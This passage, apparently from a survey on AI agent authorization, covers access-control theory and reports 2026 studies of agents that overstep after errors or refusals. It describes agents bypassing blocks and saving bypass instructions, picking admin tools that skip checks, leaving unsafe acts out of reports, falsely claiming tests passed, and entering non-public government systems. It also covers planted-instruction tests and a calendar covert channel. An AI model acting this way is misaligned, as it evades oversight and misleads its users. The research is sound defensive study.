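The set that looked best for the sales report fails because of the consultant's existing access. Removing *s* stops the agent from creating new links but does not cancel old ones, so the agent can paste records into a document that the consultant already reads. Removing *r* does not protect records the agent has already read. If the database password is on the machine, the agent can use the command line to fetch and send the data without *r*. When all three facts hold, only removing {*m*, *c*, *w*, *d*} closes every route.

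The agent's row of the access matrix doesn't show who else can open a document, what the agent did earlier or what else is on the machine. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two separate graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it can go. A review of the agent's permissions covers only the first graph, so it can miss a leak of customer data, which is a path through the second.

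### Whether an agent can get a permission back

So far the agent's permissions have stayed fixed after the withdrawal. In many systems they can change, because agents start sub-agents, install tools and receive rights from each other. An administrator who removes *m* wants to know whether the agent could ever regain it. Theorists studied this question as the *safety problem* in the 1970s.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added rules for change to Lampson's access matrix. Each rule, which they call a command, tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, makes a fixed list of changes. A change can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it:

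if "own" is in *A*[owner, file], then enter "read" into *A*[friend, file].

A starting matrix is *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands would add that right to a cell that did not contain it. Taken literally, this definition makes almost every system unsafe, since an owner can always share a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether it is safe, so that the question becomes whether the right could spread without their help.

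They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and "own" links each square to the next.
- A right that a subject holds over itself stands for the symbol in its square, and another such right marks the machine's position and state.
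- Each command carries out one step of the machine, and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.

A particular right then appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it reaches that state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every access matrix and set of commands. Harrison and colleagues also show that, for one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can decide safety from every starting matrix.

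Miller and Shapiro point out that this often overstated result shows that one can easily design rules for which safety is undecidable, not that every system has such rules. Harrison and colleagues say that somebody may still prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a class of systems. They give one for systems in which every command makes a single change, though they consider this class too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the proof of how hard that case is and offered a correction. If commands cannot create anything, safety is decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods may take far too long on large systems.

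If agents can create other agents without limit and pass on rights under arbitrary conditions, there may be no general test for whether an agent can regain a withdrawn permission. A platform designer who wants such a test has to choose simpler rules.

The take-grant model's simpler rules make security much easier to check. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, found a security test for it whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the system. The model draws the system as a graph in which an arrow between two points is labeled with the rights the first holds over the second. The "take" right lets its holder copy any right that the target has, and the "grant" right lets its holder give the target any right of its own. Subjects can also create new points and remove rights.

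*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) restates the condition for a graph containing only subjects. A subject can acquire a right if another subject already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two. The arrows may point either way. When the graph also contains passive objects, the condition is more complicated but still takes only linear time to check. For 1,000 agents and 10,000 arrows, the work is proportional to their total, 11,000, rather than to the number of possible sequences of steps.

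That the direction of the arrows does not matter may be surprising. Suppose the office agent has lost *m*, but a helper agent still has it. The office agent may grant rights to the helper, and the helper has no rights over the office agent. Rights would seem to flow only toward the helper. A sequence that Snyder uses as an illustration brings the mail permission back in four steps:

1. The office agent creates a vault, a new object that can store rights, and holds both take and grant over it.
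2. It gives the helper the right to grant things to the vault.
3. The helper grants its mail permission to the vault.
4. The office agent takes the mail permission from the vault.

The third step needs the helper's cooperation, so Snyder also studies theft, in which a subject acquires a right that no original holder gives away. Roughly, this is possible when the thief can acquire the "take" right over a holder. A holder may still unknowingly help, for instance by giving away another right that makes the theft possible. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach its new holder. An administrator could use that number to distinguish a leak that needs one careless helper from one that needs five.

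The take-grant test applies only where the platform's rules match those of the take-grant model. Tokens that expire, or delegations that hold only in certain network locations, would need extra rules, and the test might then no longer be guaranteed to run in linear time. Both results also concern whether somebody can acquire a *right*. The office agent can leak customer data without regaining *m*, so proving that it will never regain *m* does not show that the data is secure.

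An analyst could represent results in Harrison and colleagues' model by adding a right called "exported" and writing one command for each route. For example, if the agent holds *r* and *c*, the command enters "exported" into the cell for the customer records. Asking whether data can leave then means asking whether "exported" can ever appear. With the office's four routes and fixed permissions, the answer is immediately clear. But the analyst must know a route to write its command, so they cannot use the theory to find routes they have overlooked.

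### The least-privilege argument

A common response to these difficulties is to give the agent fewer permissions from the start. Applied to each tool separately, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The task's needs are known in advance.
2. The agent receives exactly the permissions that those needs require.
3. Each permission is no stronger than the task needs.
4. Therefore the agent can do nothing beyond the task.

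Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim this much for least privilege. Premises 2 and 3 describe the permissions the agent holds, but the conclusion describes its authority, meaning what it can bring about. Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means "least permission" or "least authority", and considers the difference between them enormous.

The first premise fails when an agent makes its plan while running, as with the browser agent in GitLab. For example, the office agent might discover halfway through the sales report that it needs a spreadsheet from another department. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2004) makes a related argument about ordinary software, that people who treat security as a separate concern work without knowing what the least authority would be.

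Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation in agents as any call outside the minimal set of actions that the user's request requires, and they acknowledge that this set is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". There may also be more than one minimal set. The office agent can deliver its report with either {*r*, *m*} or {*r*, *d*}. Both are minimal, so least privilege does not determine which one the agent should get. An administrator who grants both sets, in case one fails, gives the agent more permissions than the report requires.

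An agent that handles reports, meetings and correspondence in the same week usually keeps one set of permissions for all of them. Each permission is necessary for some task, but while the agent writes a sales report, it also holds permissions that only the other tasks need.

The third premise fails when a tool is too general. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that copy one file to another. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs permission for any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which could do the same job with access to nothing else.

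Many agent tools work like the first command. Developers can often narrow them, for instance by limiting a mail tool to the sales manager's address, but a command line is general by design.

Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the agent has to compute total sales and send them to an outside auditor. The administrator grants it only permission to read every customer's record, which it needs to compute the totals, and permission to send mail only to the auditor's address. Neither permission is broader than the task needs, but together they let the agent mail the auditor all the individual records.

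The argument therefore also needs the premise that the permissions together allow nothing beyond what the task requires. Inspecting the tools one by one cannot establish this. Surapani and colleagues list aggregation bounds, or limits on what an agent can do by combining permitted actions, among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

No selection from the existing permissions gives the agent least authority for the auditor's report, since the agent needs both. A defender of least privilege could answer that the administrator should have aimed for least authority anyway, and the conclusion would then nearly follow by definition, but somebody would have to build a new tool. A small program could read the records, compute the totals and pass only those to the agent, which would then have nothing confidential to mail. Miller and Shapiro recommend this kind of intermediary, and it works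 because the program's behavior is fixed. However, each task needs its own program, and the program helps only if the designer can say beforehand what the agent should see.

Applying least privilege to each tool is still useful. The agent needs neither the calendar nor the command line for the sales report, and removing both closes two of the four routes before anyone suspects a leak. Fewer permissions generally mean fewer routes to check, but they don't guarantee that none remain.

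How much a remaining route matters also depends on whether an agent would use it. Ji and colleagues assume that agents do only what the task needs unless hostile input prompts them to do more. This assumption is reasonable for a study of attacks, but it excludes an agent that is refused access and looks for another way to finish its job. The next section, "What agents do when a route is closed", covers experiments on this behavior.

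### Small, closed toolsets

Much of this difficulty comes from general tools and from permissions that can change. A developer could avoid both by giving the agent a few tools with fixed functions, no command line, and no way to add tools or start other agents. For example, the company could rebuild the office agent with two tools, one that returns weekly sales totals by region and one that writes text into a single document that only the sales manager can open. This agent can write the report but has no access to individual customer records, so no combination of its tools can reveal them.

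This reply is largely correct. With a closed toolset, nobody can give the agent new rights, so the safety problem disappears. Ten tools have only 1,024 combinations, which a program can check, provided somebody has accurately described what each tool does. For a narrow, repeated job such as a weekly report, a closed toolset is probably the best design.

However, the toolset is closed only if the systems behind it are also closed. The document that the agent writes might trigger a rule that forwards new text to a mailing list, which would give the agent authority to send mail even though its developer gave it no mail tool. The sales manager could add an outside reader to the document months after the check, or a supplier could extend a service so that an old tool does something new. In each case the agent's authority grows without any change to its list of tools, so the developer would have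 to repeat the check whenever a connected system changes.

Narrow tools can also carry information that their designer did not intend. Suppose an agent can read customer records but can write only to a calendar that outsiders can view, where it marks each working hour as busy or free. A 40-hour week gives it 40 yes-or-no choices. Encoding a ten-digit phone number takes about 33, so the agent could publish one number a week. Security researchers call this a covert channel. Miller's analysis excludes such channels and covers only effects that travel by the system's official means. A channel this slow may be acceptable to a company worried about leaking its entire customer database, but it is fast enough to leak a single password.

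The main drawback of a closed toolset is that it limits the agent to tasks somebody foresaw. If the sales manager asks why one region's sales fell, an agent that sees only totals cannot look at the orders behind them. The developer can add a tool for each new question, but every added tool creates new combinations to check. Many current systems also let agents discover tools while running. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public Model Context Protocol repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions instead of only reading data. If an agent can choose from such a collection during a task, nobody can list every combination beforehand. The alternative is to limit what can leave the environment as a whole, as covered in "Restrictions on effects, whichever tool is used".

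## What agents do when a route is closed

An open route leads to a leak only if the agent takes it. In three studies from 2026, researchers gave agents unexplained errors, a choice between narrow and broad tools, or explicit prohibitions, and recorded their responses. Some agents never crossed a boundary, while others did so in about two thirds of their runs, partly because the studies measured different things.

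### Harmless errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied what they call accidental meltdowns, in which an agent behaves unsafely after a harmless error with no attacker present. They gave agents ordinary requests, such as summarizing a file or analyzing data at a web address, in an isolated environment that could produce errors on demand. They tested nine models in five harnesses, though not in every combination. Of the 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity.

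| Error | What the user asked for | Runs | Runs with unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit (429) | An analysis of an online file | 180 | 91.7% |
| Protected file | A value from a file that only an administrator can read | 180 | 89.4% |
| File not found | A summary of a local file | 180 | 80.6% |
| Permission denied | A summary of a local file | 180 | 80.0% |
| Page not found (404) | An analysis of data at a web address | 840 | 69.5% |
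| Incomplete page | Details that are missing from the page | 180 | 14.4% |
| Missing software component | The result of running a script | 180 | 10.6% |

The table covers 1,920 runs. The other 80 were a pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, which encountered four of the seven errors and behaved unsafely in 53 runs. The missing web page accounts for almost half of all runs but hardly affects the overall rate of unsafe behavior, which is 62% when the seven errors are weighted equally. The choice of errors matters much more, since the rate would have been 12.5% if the runs had included only the last two errors in the table.

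Jha and colleagues counted 13 kinds of behavior, which they sorted into five groups:

- searching or reading far beyond the task
- misreporting what happened
- contacting outsiders without authorization
- weakening or bypassing protections
- accessing or disclosing private information

A behavior counted even if the agent only planned it, but agents usually attempted what they planned. With GPT-5, between 74% and 98% of planned behaviors became attempts, depending on the harness, and between 58% and 85% of attempts succeeded. A language model classified the behaviors, and human experts agreed with its category for 96.5% of the 260 they checked. However, a second model agreed with the first on whether a run contained a meltdown only 82% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

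The researchers also ran the same tasks without errors. In 406 successful error-free runs, they found one unsafe behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. Because the tasks and agents were the same, this is good evidence that the errors triggered the unsafe behavior. However, the comparison includes only successful runs, and many of the runs with errors could not succeed because the file or page did not exist. An agent might behave the same way whenever it cannot finish a task, even without an error message.

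One trial run during the study's setup shows how a harmless error can escalate. The researchers asked a GPT-5.2 agent to read a text file on a researcher's website, but the file did not exist. The agent widened its search until it had read every text file in that researcher's public code. One file contained a published AI safety test, which included requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

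Users often do not learn about such behavior. Agents left 49% of their medium- and high-severity behaviors out of their final reports, including 41% of those they carried out successfully. Claude Opus 4.8 left out 32% of its medium- and high-severity behaviors, successful or not.

In one of the Opus 4.8 runs, the agent was looking for data that had never existed. It received a "page not found" error, worked out that its environment was blocking the site, and stopped. But the harness was set to keep the agent going until it reached its goal, so the agent resumed, got around the block, and saved instructions for doing so again in later sessions. In its final answer, the agent disclosed the bypass but not the saved instructions.

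Errors also made runs two to three times as long, and runs with unsafe behavior were longer on average than other runs with errors. Limiting the number of steps could therefore prevent some meltdowns, but a limit strict enough to prevent most of them would also stop much ordinary work. A ten-step limit would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns and cut off 11% of the successful error-free runs. A three-step limit would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns and cut off half of those successful runs.

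More capable models did not behave more safely. Five of the 13 behaviors became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. All five require technical skill, such as getting around a website's access limits or searching through files. Letting GPT-5 reason longer did not reduce the overall rate either.

This evidence on capability comes only from OpenAI's models, and each model except GPT-5 had only 84 error runs in each harness. It could mean that stronger models are more willing to overstep, or that they are equally willing but better at finding things to try before they give up. Counting behaviors cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the risk to the user increases in both cases.

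### Broad tools where narrow ones would do

In many of the runs with errors, the agent had no permitted way to finish the task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) removes this complication with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in which a low-privilege tool can always do the job and a more powerful tool is also available.

Their definition of an over-privileged choice makes the principle of least privilege precise for a single step. For a task *x*, let *T* be the set of available tools and *p*(*t*) the privilege level of tool *t*. Let *S*(*x*) ⊆ *T* contain the tools that are sufficient for the task, and let *U*ᵢ(*x*) ⊆ *S*(*x*) contain the sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out at step *i*. Choosing tool *h* at step *i* is over-privileged exactly when

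there is a tool *l* in *U*ᵢ(*x*) with *p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*).

Suppose the office agent has one tool that can mail only the sales manager and another that can mail anyone. Under this definition, using the second tool to send her the report is over-privileged while the first might still work, but acceptable once the agent has ruled out the first.

Each scenario offers six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Two language models and then two human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task on its own. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary fault, such as a connection error, but a second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools work on the first call. An agent has five turns, and the scenario counts against it if it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones. This rule is fairly lenient, since an agent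 may escalate after trying each lower-privilege tool once, even though a retry would have worked.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent running the small model Qwen3-4B to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent tries the ordinary enrollment tool and gets an error message with instructions to retry because the service is briefly unavailable. It then switches to an administrator's tool that skips the enrollment checks, although it could have retried or used either of two other ordinary tools.

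The 11 models in the main test varied widely in how often they made over-privileged choices. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of scenarios and Llama 3.1 8B in 55.9%, and six of the 11 exceeded 30%. GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Claude's total, summed from the published breakdown, was 14 of 544 scenarios, or 2.6%. Across most models, the most common over-privileged choices were tools that use an administrator's authority or skip safety checks. Tools that affect more people or systems than necessary were the least common.

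GPT-5.2 made 53 over-privileged choices: 5 without trying any lower-privilege tool, 13 after trying one, and 35 after trying two. The rate rose faster than these counts because fewer scenarios were left at each stage. It was 0.9% at the first stage (5 of 544 scenarios) and at least 6.7% at the last (35 of at most 526, since the model had already made an over-privileged choice in 18).

Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated faults make models treat the lower-privilege tools as unreliable, but they leave the mechanism for later research. An agent might also reasonably infer from two connection errors that a whole group of services is down. But a temporary fault is not evidence that the task needs more privileges. The test instructions allowed agents to try other tools after a failure, and all six tools were available, so choosing an over-privileged tool violated least privilege but not the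 instructions.

### Prompts and training as defenses

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce over-privileged choices. The first was AgentAlign, an existing training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It lowered harmfulness scores as intended, from 67.4% to 10.5% for a Ministral model and from 41.9% to 6.7% for a Qwen2.5 model. But this training evidently does not teach a model to choose the narrower tool for a harmless request, since over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for Ministral and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for Qwen2.5.

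The second was a security principle, included in the agent's instructions, that it should prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless they were necessary, and retry at the same level before escalating. This reduced over-privileged choices, but less so after lower-privilege tools had failed, when the agent most needed the instruction.

The third was training aimed at tool choice itself, which Yang and colleagues applied to three small Qwen3 models. The models first learned from 1,994 example runs in which an agent compares the tools' privileges and distinguishes temporary faults from real limitations. They then practiced in simulated tasks and received a reward for each run, apart from small adjustments for length and efficiency:

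- 1 for finishing with lower-privilege tools alone
- 0.3 for trying all the lower-privilege tools before using a higher one
- −1 for using a higher-privilege tool earlier than that
- 0.1 for anything else

After this training, the rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B. The rates after training were 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. The training reduced these rates more than the added instructions did. The models lost little general ability, scoring between 95.8% and 100.2% of their earlier results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

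The training and test tasks did not overlap, but in both, a lower-privilege tool fails once and then works. The models may have learned to expect this pattern rather than to weigh privileges in general. A test in which the lower-privilege tool stays broken, or in which policy forbids the higher-privilege one, would help show which they learned. Even in the best result, the model made an over-privileged choice in almost one scenario in five, so this training could not replace a check outside the model.

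### Explicit prohibitions

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, independent researcher Dhuri (2026) tested newer agents at boundaries they could recognize. Dhuri wanted to know whether a rules file controls a coding agent. A rules file is a page of instructions that developers store with a project for agents to read. Dhuri deposited the predictions and analysis code in a research archive before the first run.

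Three agents met the boundaries: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri turned off their permission prompts, which would normally ask a person to approve risky actions. There were four kinds of boundary:

- *A refused request.* The approved address of a service returns "forbidden", and the documentation describes an older one marked "do not use".
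- *A destructive shortcut.* The agent's token does not work, but a more powerful one is lying in a file that the task does not need. The documentation also describes a destructive administrative command.
- *A planted instruction.* Something the agent reads tells it to send its token to another address.
- *A planted package.* A file recommends an invented software package that the task does not need.

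Each agent worked under three conditions: with no rules file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of similar length. For the first three boundaries, Dhuri put a gate between the agent and a simulated service. This simple program checked each request against a list of forbidden ones, and blocked and recorded any match.

In 90 gated steps, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode with DeepSeek made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all. At the refused address, agents stopped and reported the problem in 44 of 45 runs, including runs with the neutral file.

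The samples are too small for firm conclusions. Each boundary had 15 runs per type of file. Even if no agent tried to cross in those runs, the true rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. Dhuri had decided in advance not to give a verdict on fewer than 20 runs, so none of the predictions about boundaries received one.

Dhuri had planned to run the agents with no file and with the rules file, testing each setup both with and without the gate. A mistake in the launch script put all of these runs behind the gate, where no forbidden request could succeed. The study therefore cannot show how often these agents would have crossed a boundary without the gate, or whether the rules file would have changed that.

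Only runs with the neutral file were done without the gate, and forbidden requests reached the simulated service in 7 of those 45 runs. The gate should have little effect on whether an agent makes a first forbidden request, because the agent meets a refusal only after making one. With so few runs, the difference between 7 in 45 and 5 in 90 could easily be chance.

The rules file, which forbade using credentials not given for the task, may have affected how one agent, OpenCode, used the powerful token. OpenCode used the token it found in all 5 runs without a file and in 4 of 5 with the neutral file. With the rules file, it tried to use such a token only once in 5 runs, and the gate blocked the attempt. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove an effect.

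The file also unexpectedly lowered one agent's score on a separate set of programming tasks, in which Dhuri checked the agents' code with tests they could not see. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of these tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it, while the scores of the three other agents in this part of the study changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One rule requires operations such as payments to use a key that prevents them from taking effect twice. Codex CLI required a key for operations whose task descriptions did not mention one, so Dhuri's tests, which never supplied a key, failed.

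In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that it had finished and that all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its reading of the rule was defensible, since the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading when a requirement was unclear. The same 278 words had little effect on three agents but lowered the fourth's score by a third, so a developer who relies on such a file has to test it with each agent separately.

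### The Australian government service

According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that one of its internal models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service while researching public statistics. The model had trouble finding the figures and then acted in ways that OpenAI had not permitted. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. It has since isolated similar evaluations more strongly, restricted their internet access and added monitoring.

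On this account, the trouble began when the model had difficulty finding information, much as it did with the missing files and pages in Jha and colleagues' tests. The task concerned only public statistics, so the model had no reason to enter a non-public area. The incident shows that the behavior can affect outside organizations, but we don't know how common it is because nobody has published how many similar tasks ended without trouble.

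### Why the rates differ

| | Jha and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Dhuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent met | An error without a reason | A temporary fault | A refusal or a planted temptation |
| Permitted way to finish | Often none | Always | In some tasks |
| What counted | 13 kinds of unsafe behavior, including plans | Using a powerful tool before trying every narrower one | Sending a forbidden request |
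| Result | 65% of runs | 2.6% to 64.9% of scenarios, depending on the model | 5 of 90 gated steps |

Jha and colleagues tested agents with seven errors that they describe as harmless. Three of these, the rate limit, the protected file and the denied permission, signal that policy does not allow the call. Agents behaved unsafely in 470 of the 540 runs with these three errors (87%) and in 774 of the 1,380 runs with the other four (56%). Part of this difference arises because a refusal gives the agent a protection to bypass, which a missing software component does not. Still, the results do not support the simple explanation that agents work around faults but respect refusals, since an error code alone clearly did not make the agents stop.

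Dhuri's agents almost always stopped when they were refused an address and the documentation also marked the alternative "do not use". An agent may respect a prohibition that names the alternative more readily than a bare refusal. If so, the wording of refusals, covered under "What an agent should do after a refusal", could prevent many workarounds. But nobody has yet compared the two with the same agent and task, so this remains a hypothesis.

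It is also unclear whether newer models behave better. In Jha and colleagues' pilot, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 behaved unsafely in 53 of 80 runs, while in Dhuri's 60 boundary runs, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 made no forbidden request. But the tasks and scoring were very different, so the newer model may not be the reason. Among the OpenAI models that Jha and colleagues tested, the newer ones showed more of several unsafe behaviors. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* reports that four recent models obtained restricted data in 107 of 120 runs when the security lab Irregular tested them in a deliberately low-safeguard setting.

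The evidence that the harness matters is clearer, because Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same tasks in four harnesses. Each harness had 36 runs with a denied permission or a protected file. In those runs, GPT-5 planned or tried to raise its own privileges 8 times in one harness and 30 times in another. Unsafe behaviors in Claude Code rose from 39 to 52, over equal numbers of runs, when it used the mode that keeps it working toward a goal. Dhuri's study ran OpenCode only with DeepSeek, so either the harness or the model could explain why this agent made all five attempts.

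The rates also depend on what counts as a violation. When GPT-5 was denied a permission in Jha and colleagues' study, it planned or tried to raise its own privileges in 22 of 72 runs and advised the user to loosen the protection in 42. The study counts both as unsafe, although the user can ignore the advice. Dhuri's gate would not have recorded such advice. It also allowed OpenCode to use the powerful token for permitted requests. Counting those uses as violations would double the total from 5 to 10 of the 90 gated steps.

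Low rates are not always good, because an agent that gives up at every obstacle would score perfectly on Dhuri's boundaries but fail the Boundary-Bench tasks that have a permitted second route.

### Training for task completion

One plausible explanation for these results is how companies train agents. Jha and colleagues write that today's agents appear to be optimized for helpfulness and finishing tasks, with too little constraint on how they recover from errors. If training rewards finishing a task but not stopping at the right moment, a model that looks for another route will earn more reward than one that reports that access was refused.

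None of the three studies tested this explanation, because none examined how the companies trained their models. Jha and colleagues showed that errors lead to unsafe behavior that almost never occurs in successful runs without errors. Yang and colleagues showed that rewarding small models for choosing narrower tools can reduce over-privileged choices, but this does not show that an earlier reward caused those choices.

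Other explanations fit the same results. An agent may assume that a user who asks for a file's contents would approve of any method of reading it. It may mistake a refusal for a technical fault, which is easy when the error message gives no reason. It may also imitate the many people who have written online about getting past error messages.

Researchers could test whether rewarding only task completion leads agents to cross boundaries by training two copies of one model on the same tasks. They would reward one copy only for finishing, and the other for finishing or for stopping when a refusal leaves no permitted route. If the first copy then crossed more boundaries in unfamiliar tasks, rewarding only completion would be a likely cause. If both crossed them equally often, researchers would have to look for another cause, perhaps in what agents infer from the user's request.

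## What it means to scope a permission to a goal

Training may make agents less likely to overstep, but an administrator can also limit what they are able to do. One way is to tie an agent's permissions to its goal, so that an agent writing a sales report can do what the report requires and nothing else. People use this description for three arrangements that treat the same calls differently once the office agent has lost its mail sender.

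### Three proposals with the same name

Suppose the office agent's task, *k*, is to write the weekly sales report and get it to the sales manager. Let *o* be an operation the agent attempts, and let *e* be the record of its earlier calls and their results.

- *Task-selected grants.* The task determines which permissions the agent receives. If *P*(*k*) is that set of permissions, the system allows *o* when every permission that *o* uses is in *P*(*k*).
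- *Task-authorized operations.* The task determines which calls the agent may make, including their arguments. The system allows *o* when *o* is in *C*(*k*, *e*), the set of calls that the task requires at that point.
- *Outcome rules.* A rule forbids a result *B*, whichever route would produce it. The system refuses *o* if carrying it out after *e* would bring about *B*.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a form of task-selected grants, in which a classifier predicts the necessary permissions from the task's description. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues for task-authorized operations. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance. If the balance turns out to be $1,200, the task authorizes paying the card company $300, but not paying it $301 or paying anyone else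 $300. Since the right amount depends on an earlier result, *C* has to depend on *e* as well as on *k*.

Both of these are task-scoped permissions, which come from a particular task and end with it. An outcome rule need not refer to the agent's task. It serves the goal of whoever wrote it, such as an administrator who wants to keep customer data inside the company, and it stays in force after the task ends.

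Suppose that after the withdrawal, the task-selected grants let the agent read customer records and edit documents. The task-authorized operations are reading the records and writing the report into one new document in the sales manager's folder. The outcome rule forbids customer data from leaving the company.

| What the agent tries to do | Task-selected grants | Task-authorized operations | Outcome rule |
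|---|---|---|---|
| Write the report in the manager's folder | Permit | Permit | Permits |
| Put customer records in an invitation to an outside guest | Refuse | Refuse | Refuses |
| Paste customer records into a document that an outside consultant can open | Permit | Refuse | Refuses |
| Erase last month's report | Permit | Refuse | Permits |
| Invite the sales manager to a meeting about the report | Refuse | Refuse | Permits |

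Task-selected grants do not stop the leak to the consultant because permission to edit documents does not depend on what the agent writes or who can read it. Allowing only task-authorized operations is the strictest rule, but it also blocks a harmless meeting. The outcome rule stops both leaks but does not protect last month's report.

Task-selected grants can also undo a withdrawal. The system might have let the agent read records and send mail before the administrator removed the mail sender. If the system selects permissions again afterward, it may grant the calendar instead, because the task still needs a means of delivery. With task-authorized operations, the user's wording affects what the agent may do. "Mail the report to the sales manager" authorizes only a message, so the agent has to go back to the user, whereas "get the report to the sales manager" could authorize the shared folder.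 Sharma and colleagues assume that the tools a task needs exist, and treat a missing tool as a limit on what the agent can do, not as an authorization problem. After a deliberate withdrawal, however, the tool is missing because of an authorization decision.

### Permissions that follow the work

Organizing access control around tasks is an older idea than language models. Thomas and Sandhu proposed it in *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* (1993) as an alternative to considering only who may do what to which object, and developed it further in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (1997). They objected that an entry in an access matrix lets its holder repeat an operation any number of times, whatever stage the work has reached. In practice, administrators switch permissions on too early or too late, and the permissions probably stay on long after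 the work is finished.

Thomas and Sandhu modeled their alternative on signing a paper form. When a sales clerk named Tom signs order 1208, his signature allows certain things to happen to that order for a limited time. The computer equivalent, an authorization-step, specifies who can give the approval, which permissions it switches on, how many times each one works and when the approval ends. In the classical model, the set of permissions *P* contains combinations of a subject from *S*, an object from *O* and an action from *A*. Thomas and Sandhu added the usage and validity counts *U* and the authorization-steps *AS*:

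classical: *P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A*

task-based: *P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A* × *U* × *AS*

The same person can therefore hold a permission in one step of a job and lack it in the next. An authorization can also be put on hold, which suspends its permissions until somebody lifts the hold, whereas revoking it is permanent. This distinction would be useful in the office, where an administrator who suspects a leak could put mail on hold during the investigation. An agent that learned of the hold would know more than it could from an "unauthorized" code.

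This model comes closest to task-selected grants, with limits on time and use. A usage count of one would stop the office agent from mailing the report twice, but not from putting the wrong data in the one message it sends. The model also suits an agent less well than it suits work with steps set in advance, such as processing an order. Thomas and Sandhu were still building a prototype in 1997, so the paper has no evidence of how well the approach worked.

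### Permissions that depend on the reason

Privacy rules raise a different problem, because they often let a person read a record for one reason but not for another. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, attached purposes to the data itself. They arranged purposes in a tree that runs from general to specific. For example, marketing includes direct marketing, which in turn includes contact by email, phone and post. Each item of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones, and each request has an access purpose, *a*. The system grants the request only if both of these hold:

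- *a* is an allowed purpose or lies below one in the tree.
- *a* is not a prohibited purpose, and does not lie above or below one.

Suppose a customer's record allows direct marketing but prohibits email marketing. A request for phone marketing succeeds. A request for direct marketing in general fails, even though the record allows it, because direct marketing includes email. Prohibitions always override permissions here, so a user cannot bypass one by giving an otherwise acceptable purpose.

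The system still has to find out the purpose of each request. In Byun and colleagues' design, users state the purpose and the system checks that their role permits it. Roles can carry conditions. For example, only members of the online marketing team who handle service updates can request data for that purpose.

In *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard (2009) object that one role can serve several purposes. A physician, for example, may read the same file to treat the patient or to do research. They instead infer the purpose from the workflow, the ordered set of tasks that the request is part of. The same medical test therefore has a different purpose in a treatment workflow than in a research workflow.

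They also point out that a purpose can be abstract or concrete. If Alice gives a bookstore her address "for delivering goods", she presumably means the delivery of her own book, not any delivery to anyone. Their model covers only the abstract purpose, but they suggest tying her permission to the run of the workflow that delivers her book. That would resemble a task-authorized operation, because the permission would apply to one delivery and end with it.

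### Actions as parts of a plan

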